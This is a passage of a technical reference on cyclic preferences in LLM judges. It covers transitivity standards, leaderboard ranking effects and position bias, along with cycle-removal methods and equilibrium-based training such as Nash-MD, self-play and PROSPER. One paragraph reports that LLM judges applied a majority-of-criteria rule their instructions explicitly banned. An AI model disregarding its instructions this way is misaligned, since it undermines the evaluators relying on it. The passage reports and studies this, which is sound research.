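- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the closer of the other two results.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the more decisive of them.

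The earlier example, with 70% for A over B, B over C and A over C, meets even the strong standard. With enough data, the model would therefore assign a high probability to these preferences being transitive, even though they have a cyclic part.

Known facts about each pair of responses could help explain cycles in preference labels. If a researcher adds a plain difference to the statistical model, such as one response being 50 words longer, it affects only the ranking. A difference that counts only once it reaches a threshold, such as an honesty gap of at least two points, can also affect the cyclic part. If adding this threshold made the unexplained cyclic part disappear, that would be evidence that the judge uses a rule like the employer's in Tversky's example.

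Okahara and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where it recovered the parts accurately, and applied it to two data sets on dominance among animals, but not to preference labels for chatbot responses. The model also can't settle the dispute between Tversky and Regenwetter's group. A person whose ranking keeps changing can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, and the fitted model would contain a cycle even if that person never held a cyclic preference.

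The data requirements are modest for an LLM judge. Comparing every pair among eight responses 20 times takes 560 comparisons per prompt, or 56,000 for 100 prompts. Collecting that many from human labelers would be a large project, and the labelers might remember their earlier answers, in which case the repetitions would not be independent.

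## Do cycles spoil the ranking of models, and should they be removed?

Cycles in an LLM judge's preferences can change which chatbot comes first on a leaderboard. The benchmark AlpacaEval compares every chatbot's responses with those of one fixed opponent, GPT-4-Turbo, and scores each chatbot by how often the judge prefers its responses. Ranking 20 chatbots this way takes 19 matchups instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. But the ranking is reliable only if results against one opponent carry over to other opponents.

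### One cycle, three rankings

Suppose a judge prefers chatbot A to B, B to C and C to A, each time in 60% of comparisons. The ranking then depends entirely on which chatbot serves as the fixed opponent (a chatbot's win rate against itself is 50%):

| Fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| **B** | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
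| **C** | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each chatbot comes first in one ranking and last in another. More prompts would not help, because all three rankings follow correctly from the judge's preferences.

The choice of opponent can also change the ranking when there is no cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 65%. With B as the opponent, A ranks above B. With C as the opponent, B ranks above A because it wins 70% of the time and A wins only 65%, even though the judge usually prefers A to B. Apart from the effects of chance, the order of two chatbots can change with the opponent only if the preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of the three standards in the previous section. Cycles violate it, but so do many preferences without a cycle, so a ranking that changes with the opponent doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

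### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues looked for both effects among 20 chatbots, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, they showed the judge a pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave to each response. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

With ties, three pairs have 27 possible combinations of results. Thirteen of these fit a ranking, and Xu and colleagues count the other 14 as non-transitive. Only two of the 14 are cycles. Another is a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C, which is what one would expect from a judge that can't see small differences. The researchers also counted without the tie zone, which leaves practically only the cycles. They did this for four triples of chatbots:

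| Quality gaps in the triple | GPT-4-Turbo, all 14 patterns | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie zone | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all 14 patterns | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more non-transitive. That is true of the broad count of non-transitive cases, but cycles average 1.3% of prompts for both judges. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, most of these cases are inconsistent near-ties. Coin flips would make 25% of the triples cyclic, so both judges produce far fewer cycles than chance would.

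Other judges seem to produce more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Since the questions and procedures differ from those of Xu and colleagues, the figures don't show that newer judges are worse.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far each win probability was from the one the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two. They call this deviation "soft" non-transitivity, although transitive preferences can deviate too. It was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

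### Close matches and position bias

Across all triples of the 20 chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's results were most often non-transitive when the three chatbots were about equally good. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) cites older work in social choice theory that found the same for near-equal options in general. Random error would cause this pattern, because small errors can reverse only close comparisons. Conflicting strengths could also cause it, because they matter most when no response is better overall.

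Position bias can produce cycles without any randomness. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if the three pairs are shown as A then B, B then C, and C then A. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order within each pair changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts.

GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent. On the closely matched triple, all three of its verdicts stayed the same on 217 of the 805 prompts when the order of the responses was swapped. Only one of those 217 prompts had a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause of non-transitive results, because some remain after the swap, but only one prompt supports that argument for this triple. But verdicts are most likely to stay the same when one response is clearly better, which is also when conflicting strengths are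 least likely to matter. The low rate of cycles among stable verdicts therefore doesn't rule out that conflicting strengths cause some cycles when responses are close in quality.

Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging its verdicts produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive results than showing each pair in one random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased non-transitive results, because its opposite verdicts in the two orders averaged out to near-ties.

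The researchers then tried six ways of instructing GPT-4-Turbo on the same closely matched triple. These are counts out of 805 prompts:

| Instructions to the judge | All three verdicts survive the swap | Non-transitive | Non-transitive, no tie zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better response | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Pick, using a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reason first, using a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
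| Reason first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reason first, using a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist slightly reduced the broad count but left the number of cycles at 23. Reasoning first made the judge less sensitive to order, yet doubled the count without the tie zone from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out criteria that the judge would otherwise not use. All but one of the 47 cases were on prompts where order still changed a verdict, so unstable reasoning is at least as likely an explanation. (In the last two rows, the counts without the tie zone may include ties that the judge declared, so they are not all cycles.)

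### Did the cycles affect the ranking?

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 chatbots when they averaged over all prompts. When they kept only one of the four judgements for each comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle was probably noise, since it disappears when all four judgements are included.

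The ranking still depended on the opponent. Each of the 20 chatbots took a turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of chatbots kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of chatbots had the same rank in any two of these rankings. This is a strict measure, because when two neighbours swap places, both count as changed. Since there was no cycle among the chatbots, the differences must come from chance or the milder kind of violation, as when GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied in direct comparison but had win rates of 72% and 68% against Claude 3 Opus.

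As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other, with Bradley–Terry scores computed from the results. They compared the rankings with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed opponent, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
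| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The Kendall correlation depends on how many pairs of chatbots the two rankings put in the same order. With the correction for length, the round-robin ranking ordered about 13 of the 190 pairs differently from the human ranking, compared with 17 for the fixed-opponent ranking. Correcting for the judge's bias towards long responses improved the ranking much more than changing the tournament did.

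The round robin also uses ten times as many judgements as comparison with a fixed opponent, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a fixed opponent would do equally well with as many. They also propose a smaller tournament that matches each new chatbot with a few opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20, a newcomer needs about five matchups instead of 19, and the resulting ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round robin's did.

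A round robin doesn't remove cycles. In the example at the start of this section, it would treat A, B and C equally by giving them the same score, so a developer who needs a strict order would have to get it some other way.

### Deleting preferences until no cycle remains

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, propose a method called PGED that combines several judges and then deletes preferences. It represents the judgements as a graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Suppose three judges compare A, B and C:

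| | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 3 | 0 |
| **B over C** | 3 | 0 |
| **C over A** | 2 | 1 |

PGED first adds up the votes, so the arrow from A to B has weight 3, the arrow from C to A has weight 2 and the arrow from A to C has weight 1. It then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose deletion removes every cycle. Finding the best set is too slow for large graphs, so PGED uses a shortcut:

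1. Place any response that has no wins left at the end of the order, and take it out of the graph.
2. Place any response that has no losses left at the front of the order, and take it out.
3. If neither kind exists, take the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses and place it next from the front.
4. Repeat until every response has a place, then delete all arrows that point backwards.

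Here A has a surplus of 2, B has 0 and C has −2, so A goes first, followed by B and then C. PGED deletes the only backward arrow, which runs from C to A. The final ranking puts A above C, although two of the three judges preferred C.

Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem. They assume that a true order exists, possibly with some pairs unordered, and that each judge independently reverses any true preference with a probability below 50%. The chance that PGED recovers all the true preferences then approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. The theorem can't show that cycles are errors, because it assumes that the true preferences contain none. It also assumes that judges err independently, but language models often share biases, such as favoring long responses.

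In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question on five benchmarks, and judges chose one answer. These are the average scores:

| Judges and method | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three small judges together | 54.87 | 56.98 |

Deletion helped every judge by one to two points, but the comparison may overstate the benefit. PGED ranks responses by how many others they can reach along the arrows, and within a cycle every response can reach every other. If the version without deletion uses the same ranking rule, all the responses in a cycle tie. Ranking by Bradley–Terry scores, which avoids this problem, reached 53.88 with Qwen2-72B as the judge, only 1.1 points below the result with deletion.

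Four of the five benchmarks consist of programming, maths or other questions with checkable answers. For such questions it is reasonable to assume that the true preferences are transitive, because correct answers are better than wrong ones and equally correct answers tie. A cycle must then contain at least one preference that the facts don't support. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o produced a cycle on 64% of programming problems when it compared ten solutions by the same model. Ten solutions form 120 triples, which gives many chances for a cycle, and many of the solutions may have been equally correct, so even a good judge would often have had no basis for choosing between them.

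The fifth benchmark is AlpacaEval, where most prompts have no single right answer. Deletion raised the combined judges' score from 30.98 to 32.95. Bradley–Terry scores from Qwen2-72B alone gave 32.91, so on open-ended prompts PGED matched a simpler method that used a larger judge.

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to rank 30 chatbots, and deletion raised the average correlation with the reference ranking from 70.72 to 72.50. But the reference was AlpacaEval's own ranking, which depends on a fixed opponent, so it is a doubtful standard for a method meant to improve on such rankings.

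### Filtering a judge's training data

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles earlier. Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a large one, and the small judge may learn the large one's inconsistencies. To prevent this, ELSPR filters the verdicts before training.

For each prompt, the large judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared every pair of responses from 14 chatbots, in both orders. If the two orders gave different winners, the pair counted as a tie. ELSPR then looks for groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other. Within each group, it ranks the responses by their number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

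Yu and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the raw and the filtered verdicts, and tested them on responses from seven other chatbots:

| Measure | Raw verdicts | Filtered verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses in non-transitive groups | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with human labels | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with the human ranking of chatbots | 0.96 | 0.97 |

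Removing a random 20% of the verdicts hardly changed the first measure on most test sets, so the improvement comes from which verdicts ELSPR removes.

On the first measure, Yu and colleagues report 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a share of responses, not of triples, and ties inflate it. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except that it calls each pair of neighbours a tie, the ties link all seven into one group, and the measure is 100% although there is no cycle.

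The judge became much more consistent, but its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions with human labels. One reason may be that there is little room for improvement, since human annotators agree with one another only 65.7% of the time, according to the figure Yu and colleagues cite. Another is that a judge can be consistent without having good judgement, since one that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle.

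In an appendix, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that cycles can come from differences too small for the judge to perceive or from conflicts between criteria, such as rigour, vividness and richness. ELSPR treats both kinds of cycle the same way, although conflicts between criteria involve no mistake about any single criterion.

### Removing cycles during training

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training a chatbot. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. The method orders the responses with a version of PGED's shortcut, deletes the arrows that point backward in that order, and sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

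If three responses form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), each has one win and one loss, so all three get a reward of zero and the chatbot learns nothing from comparing them. Deleting the preference for C over A changes the rewards to +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. This is an improvement if that preference was a mistake. But if the three preferences are equally strong, the graph provides no reason to delete one rather than another, so the chatbot learns an arbitrary order.

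The paper reports cycles in 5.0% of sets of four responses for GPT-5.2 and up to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It attributes them mainly to random error, but this follows from its noise model and is not a separate finding. Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark when trained with cycles deleted and 51.6 when trained on plain win rates, with a reported uncertainty of about one point on each score. The gap was 0.6 points on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Results on two other benchmarks also mostly favoured deletion.

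An earlier version of the paper compares ways of dealing with the cycles, again on Arena-Hard:

| Treatment of cycles | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain win rates) | 51.2 |
| Break cycles at random | 51.6 |
| Reverse preferences | 51.0 |
| Delete the smallest set of preferences | 52.7 |

If the deleted preferences were simply wrong, reversing them should help at least as much as deleting them, but reversal did no better than leaving the cycles alone. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the method sometimes reverses the wrong preference. The result would also make sense if some of these preferences were not errors, but the differences are so small that it is weak evidence either way.

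The same version found that judging instructions with higher accuracy also produced more cycles:

| Judging instructions | Accuracy | Sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

The correlation is 0.98, but it comes from only four sets of instructions. Ties could explain part of it, because they don't create arrows, so instructions that lead to more ties leave fewer chances for a cycle. In any case, a developer who chose instructions by cycle rate alone would have picked the least accurate ones.

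### Error or structure?

One argument for removing cycles comes from questions with right answers, where a cycle is certainly an error and deleting preferences led judges to choose better answers. Cycles are also concentrated where errors are likely, in close matches and in verdicts that change with the order of the answers. In *ELSPR*, deleting the preferences behind cycles improved consistency more than the control, which deleted other preferences at random.

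But most of this evidence doesn't apply to open-ended prompts, where nobody has shown that a true, transitive ranking exists. The gains in agreement with people on such prompts are small. Deletion can also overrule real opinions. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) illustrates Condorcet's paradox with three raters. Each preference in the cycle has the support of two of them, so deleting any one overrules a majority, even though no rater made a mistake.

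*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence for structure in a single judge's preferences. Seven language models repeatedly compared every pair among 50 items, with four wordings and with each pair shown in both orders. In a task about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

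Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain such choices. They measured how far the preferences in each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then compared the average with what such a ranking would produce. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than noise would explain, and they remained significant when the researchers fixed the wording and the order. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. On this view, a judge resembles a group of voters who disagree, and a single score leaves out that disagreement.

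However, two of the four tasks had factual answers (which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life), and the models violated transitivity there too. Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives looked like a mixture of about 4.5 rankings, but only one ranking of half-lives is correct, so a stable, structured pattern can still be wrong. The paper's test also detects violations that fall short of a cycle, and its explanation is that each underlying ranking is transitive. The paper is therefore better evidence for keeping several rankings than for any judge holding a cyclic preference.

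### Which findings would tell them apart?

"Error" covers both random mistakes and systematic ones, and "structure" covers both disagreement and a judge's way of weighing criteria. Different findings point to different causes:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The cycle disappears when the judge repeats the comparisons | random error |
| The verdicts change when the responses swap places | position bias |
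| The cycle persists on a question with a right answer | systematic error |
| Different judges have different but consistent rankings | disagreement between judges |
| The cycle persists, and its direction follows from ratings on conflicting criteria | the judge's rule for combining criteria |

Developers therefore shouldn't necessarily respect a cycle just because it survives repetition and swapping. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges exact scores on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to assess any text. The instructions didn't settle which response should win when the criteria conflicted, and they banned choosing by a majority of criteria. The judges still picked winners that the instructions didn't support in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. All 577 choices that stayed the same after a change of order followed the banned majority rule.

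A judge that follows this rule will produce a cycle whenever three responses lead on different criteria in the pattern shown in the first ratings table in this reference. The cycle will recur each time the comparisons are repeated, whichever response is shown first. It would come from applying a rule that the judge's instructions forbid, so it would be neither random nor a considered preference.

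Removing cycles should also be judged by a standard that doesn't reward consistency, such as human verdicts or test results, and it should help more than randomly deleting the same amount of data. *ELSPR* includes the random deletion but reports only consistency measures for it, not agreement with people.

### What removal does to a constructed cycle

A constructed cycle automatically survives repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the responses. The rule behind the labels in CyclicPreference computes them from stored ratings, so the result is the same however often it is applied and whichever response comes first. The labels could change only if the responses were rated again.

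*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which studies cycles among benchmark scores, gives a way to measure how easily that could happen. For each win in a cycle, it finds the smallest score gap that supports the win. The smallest of these gaps is the cycle's buffer. In the Mississippi Arts Center example, A beats B by three points on honesty, B beats C by two on truthfulness, and C beats A by three on instruction following. The buffer is two points, so small rating errors wouldn't break the cycle. But B's high rating for truthfulness is the doubtful one, and lowering it from 5 to 3 would break the cycle.

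ELSPR would discard all three labels in this cycle, because each response has one win and the new ranking makes them tie. PGED would delete only one label. If all three count equally, the choice is arbitrary, and the final order could be A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. If PGED used the rating gaps as weights, it would delete B over C and arrive at C-A-B, which is the order of the average ratings. That result is sensible, but a developer who has the ratings could get it by averaging them.

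Each label is correct about its own criterion, so deleting it as noise discards information that a model could use if the label also stated the criterion. But there is no reason to protect the cycle as someone's preference, because nobody compared the three responses overall. If people did compare them and consistently chose C over A, A over B and C over B, the label "B over C" would be wrong as an overall preference, even if B is more truthful than C.

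## What should a model be trained towards when preferences are cyclic?

A developer who decides to keep a cycle still needs a goal for training. An obvious goal is the Condorcet winner, the response that the judge prefers to every other. If there isn't one, the judge prefers some other response to whichever one the chatbot settles on. The usual proposal in that case is to train the chatbot to choose among several responses, each with a suitable probability, rather than always give a single best one.

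### The von Neumann winner

Preferences between responses can be treated as a game. Two players each choose a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response a judge prefers wins. If the responses form a cycle, a player who always chooses A will lose to an opponent who switches to C, so a player does better to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. This game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose responses with the same probabilities. Those probabilities are called the von Neumann winner, and no single response beats it more than half the time.

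*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) introduced the name "von Neumann winner" and extended the idea to cases where the best choice depends on the situation, as the best response depends on the prompt. Such a winner exists because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem implies that a player can guarantee the same result, here 50%, whether they announce their probabilities before or after the opponent does.

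Take a cycle with unequal preferences:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| **B** | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| **C** | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving each response. The mixture has to win at least half the time against A, B and C. Counting only the part of each win rate above or below 50%, this requires

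against A: 0.1c − 0.4b ≥ 0,
against B: 0.4a − 0.1c ≥ 0,
against C: 0.1b − 0.1a ≥ 0.

So c is at least 4b and at most 4a, while b is at least a. That is possible only if a = b and c = 4a, which gives A and B one sixth each and C two thirds.

C gets the largest share because the contest between A and B is the most lopsided. In any cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A player who often chooses A invites the opponent to choose C. If the player often chooses C instead, the opponent's only winning answer is B, but B loses so badly to A that a small share of A is enough to deter the opponent from choosing it. Other methods would not favor C. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs would give A the highest score, because A has the best average, and PGED, the deletion method from the previous section, would put C last.

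The von Neumann winner guarantees a win rate of at least 50% on average over many draws, but a user who receives A would still probably have preferred C. If the cycle comes from a judge's mistake on a factual question, the mixture gives wrong answers part of the time. The mixture can also change abruptly. If the judge prefers C to A 51% of the time instead of 60%, C's share rises to 78%. At 49%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and gets 100%. Training towards A when the judge actually prefers C 51% of the time does little harm, but the chatbot's behaviour still depends heavily on a close comparison.

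### Nash learning from human feedback

The algebra is easy for three responses, but a chatbot has too many possible responses to list. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train the chatbot to play the game instead. A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so it can represent a mixture. They replace the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses together as input, as PairRM does. The chatbot writes one response, an opponent writes another, and training makes the chatbot's response more likely if the preference model favors it.

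They also penalize the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this training. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it makes the equilibrium unique. The penalty also changes which mixture is the equilibrium. Each response's probability is then proportional to

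μ(y) · exp(P(y over π) / τ),

where μ(y) is the reference model's probability for response y, P(y over π) is how often y beats the equilibrium mixture, and τ is the weight of the penalty. With a reference model that gives A, B and C equal probability and τ = 0.1, the example's equilibrium is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. The sudden jump near 50% also disappears, because the penalized equilibrium changes smoothly with the preferences.

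When preferences are cyclic, training can keep returning to the same responses, because each update changes which response does best against the chatbot. With many standard methods, only the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the chatbot against a blend of its current version and the reference model. They prove that the latest version then approaches the penalized equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to 1/T after T updates. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't possible with a neural network.

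In an experiment on summarizing texts by Munos and colleagues, a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 14 trained models against one another. The best Nash-MD version beat all the others, including a model trained with an ordinary reward model, which it beat 59.8% of the time. The researchers say this does not show that their method is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference. The results also contain a small cycle, in which the reward-trained model beat a self-play model, which beat another Nash-MD version, which beat the reward-trained model. Two of those three wins were by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the cycle is probably noise, and it doesn't affect the choice of model because the best version has a clear lead.

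They argue for the equilibrium because it respects differences between people. In one example, group 1 prefers the second of three responses to the first, group 2 prefers the first to the third, and group 3 prefers the third to the second. Nobody has any other preference. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a model trained with a reward model gives only the first response. The equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, which change only slightly if the groups' sizes change slightly.

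The equilibrium avoids giving everyone the same response, but its shares don't represent how many people favor each one. Munos and colleagues describe each response as the one that some group prefers, yet the third response's 30% share corresponds to group 1, whose members have no preference between it and either alternative. They only prefer the second response to the first.

### Self-play on constructed cycles

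*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one model can play both sides of the game. This works because the game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same probabilities and follow the same update rule stay identical. In practice, the model produces several responses, a judge compares them, and each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

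This reward, unlike an ordinary one, changes as the model changes. If the model starts with equal shares of A, B and C from the example, A wins 60% of the time against the model's own mixture, C 50% and B 40%, counting a response against itself as a tie. Training therefore increases A's share, mostly by reducing B's. Once B's share drops below one sixth, C has a higher win rate than A, and C's share starts to catch up with A's. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the model's versions over all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner, even if the shares in the latest version keep cycling.

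The method was tested on two constructed cycles. One came from pooling three simulated populations in different proportions, where each population had a consistent ranking of three options. Self-play found the von Neumann winner almost exactly across a range of proportions. A method that kept updating a reward model during training typically ended up choosing one option nearly all the time.

In the other experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and only its final position counted. A position lost to positions in the next 45-degree slice around the centre, and within a slice, positions farther out won. By symmetry, the von Neumann winner should cover all directions equally and stay away from the centre. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles with a radius of about 10. Averaged over training, this matches the predicted mixture, but the policy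 at any single point does not. The practical version of the algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, so a developer who needs the mixture would have to do something else, such as keep several policies.

Constructed cycles suit these tests because the researchers know, at least roughly, what the right answer is. The tests show that the method can find a von Neumann winner, but not that people want a model to behave like one. None of the experiments used a language model. When Swamy and colleagues used a true reward and flipped some labels at random, self-play matched the reward-model method on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. They suggest that learning a reward model helps by averaging out noise. A developer whose cycles come mostly from random labeling errors therefore has some reason to keep the reward model.

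### Keeping the criteria apart

Both methods start from one overall preference for each pair, so they can't distinguish a cycle caused by conflicting criteria from any other cycle. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) collects a separate preference for each criterion without combining them into one. Comparing two options then gives a list of win rates, such as 70% for comfort and 35% for speed.

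Someone still has to decide which lists of win rates are acceptable, and Bhatia and colleagues call these lists the target set. The target set might be all lists with at least 40% on both criteria, or all lists with at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose win rates come closest to the target set against the worst possible opponent. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the same as the von Neumann winner.

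With several criteria, the minimax theorem no longer holds. Two responses are enough to see why. Suppose A always beats B on honesty, B always beats A on helpfulness, and the target is at least 50% on both:

- A player who moves second can copy the opponent's probabilities, which gives exactly 50% on each criterion.
- A player who moves first and gives A with probability p gets only p/2 on honesty if the opponent always chooses A, and (1 − p)/2 on helpfulness if the opponent always chooses B. The best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees only 25%.

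The order of play therefore matters, and the guarantee for self-play no longer holds because its proof relies on order making no difference. This example contains no cycle, so conflict between the criteria is enough to invalidate the guarantee, even if each criterion gives a consistent ranking.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea in a study of simulated self-driving cars. Fifty online workers compared five driving policies (programs that control the car) on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and gave an overall preference. Policy C beat each of the other four overall, with 57% to 75% of the votes. It was therefore a Condorcet winner, so the study did not test cyclic preferences.

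The researchers chose two target sets before collecting the data, computed a mixture for each, and asked 41 workers to compare the mixtures with the original policies. 66% preferred one mixture to policy C, while 71% preferred policy C to the other mixture. The one-sided p-value for the successful mixture is 0.03, uncorrected for testing two mixtures. The choice of target set clearly matters, and the theory doesn't include a method for choosing one.

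The successful mixture used policy E 65% of the time and policy C 31%. If a mixture's win rate were the average of its parts' win rates, it would have beaten C only about 42% of the time. The difference probably comes from how the study mixed policies. The car chose a policy at random every 18 time steps, so a single drive could combine several, and people judged the whole drive. A chatbot that randomly picks one of several finished responses shows the user only that response, so its average win rate must equal the average of its parts' win rates. The study's result therefore doesn't apply directly to such a chatbot.

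### How PROSPER trains a chatbot

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose PROSPER, a method that applies the Blackwell winner to language models. Each item on a prompt's checklist is a criterion. The goal is a chatbot that does as well as possible on its worst item, against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat. If the opponent could be any chatbot, even good chatbots might look bad, and training an opponent would take a lot of computation. PROSPER therefore penalizes the opponent for moving away from the reference model.

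This penalty makes the problem much easier. For any item, the worst opponent has an exact formula: it gives the reference model's responses, but gives more weight to those that the current chatbot tends to lose to. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses, and the chatbot beats one 80% of the time and the other 40%. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the opponent gives the harder response 88% of the time. The worst weighting of the checklist is also simple, because it always puts all the weight on one item. Each round of training then goes as follows:

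1. For each prompt, sample responses from the current chatbot and from the reference model.
2. Have the judge compare them on every checklist item.
3. Find the item on which the chatbot does worst against the reweighted reference responses.
4. Score new responses by their win rate on that item, with the same extra weight on difficult opponents.
5. Adjust the chatbot so that the relative probabilities of two responses change in proportion to the difference in their scores.

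For each prompt, training therefore targets the item on which the chatbot is currently weakest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that at least one version of the chatbot produced during training comes close to the best achievable worst case, provided that the adjustments in step 5 are accurate and the reference model sometimes gives the kinds of responses the best chatbot would give. In their experiments, they estimated the weakest item from only two responses from each model, so some items will look weakest by chance.

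### What the training results show

Zhang, Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared PROSPER with three alternatives. One is the weighted checklist discussed earlier, and the other two are variants of PROSPER. In the single-verdict variant, the judge gives one overall preference based on the whole checklist. The fixed-opponent variant keeps the items separate but always compares against the unweighted reference model.

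| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 |
| Weighted checklist | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 |

PROSPER scores 6.7 points higher than the weighted checklist on Arena-Hard, but the two methods differ in more than how they treat cycles. PROSPER's judge compares responses in pairs, while the weighted checklist scores them one at a time. The gap on length-controlled AlpacaEval also depends on the version of the baseline. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained their own version, which scored 17.24, but the version its developers released scored 28.08. They call the two versions comparable, which is true on Arena-Hard (42.5 and 42.2)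 but not on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

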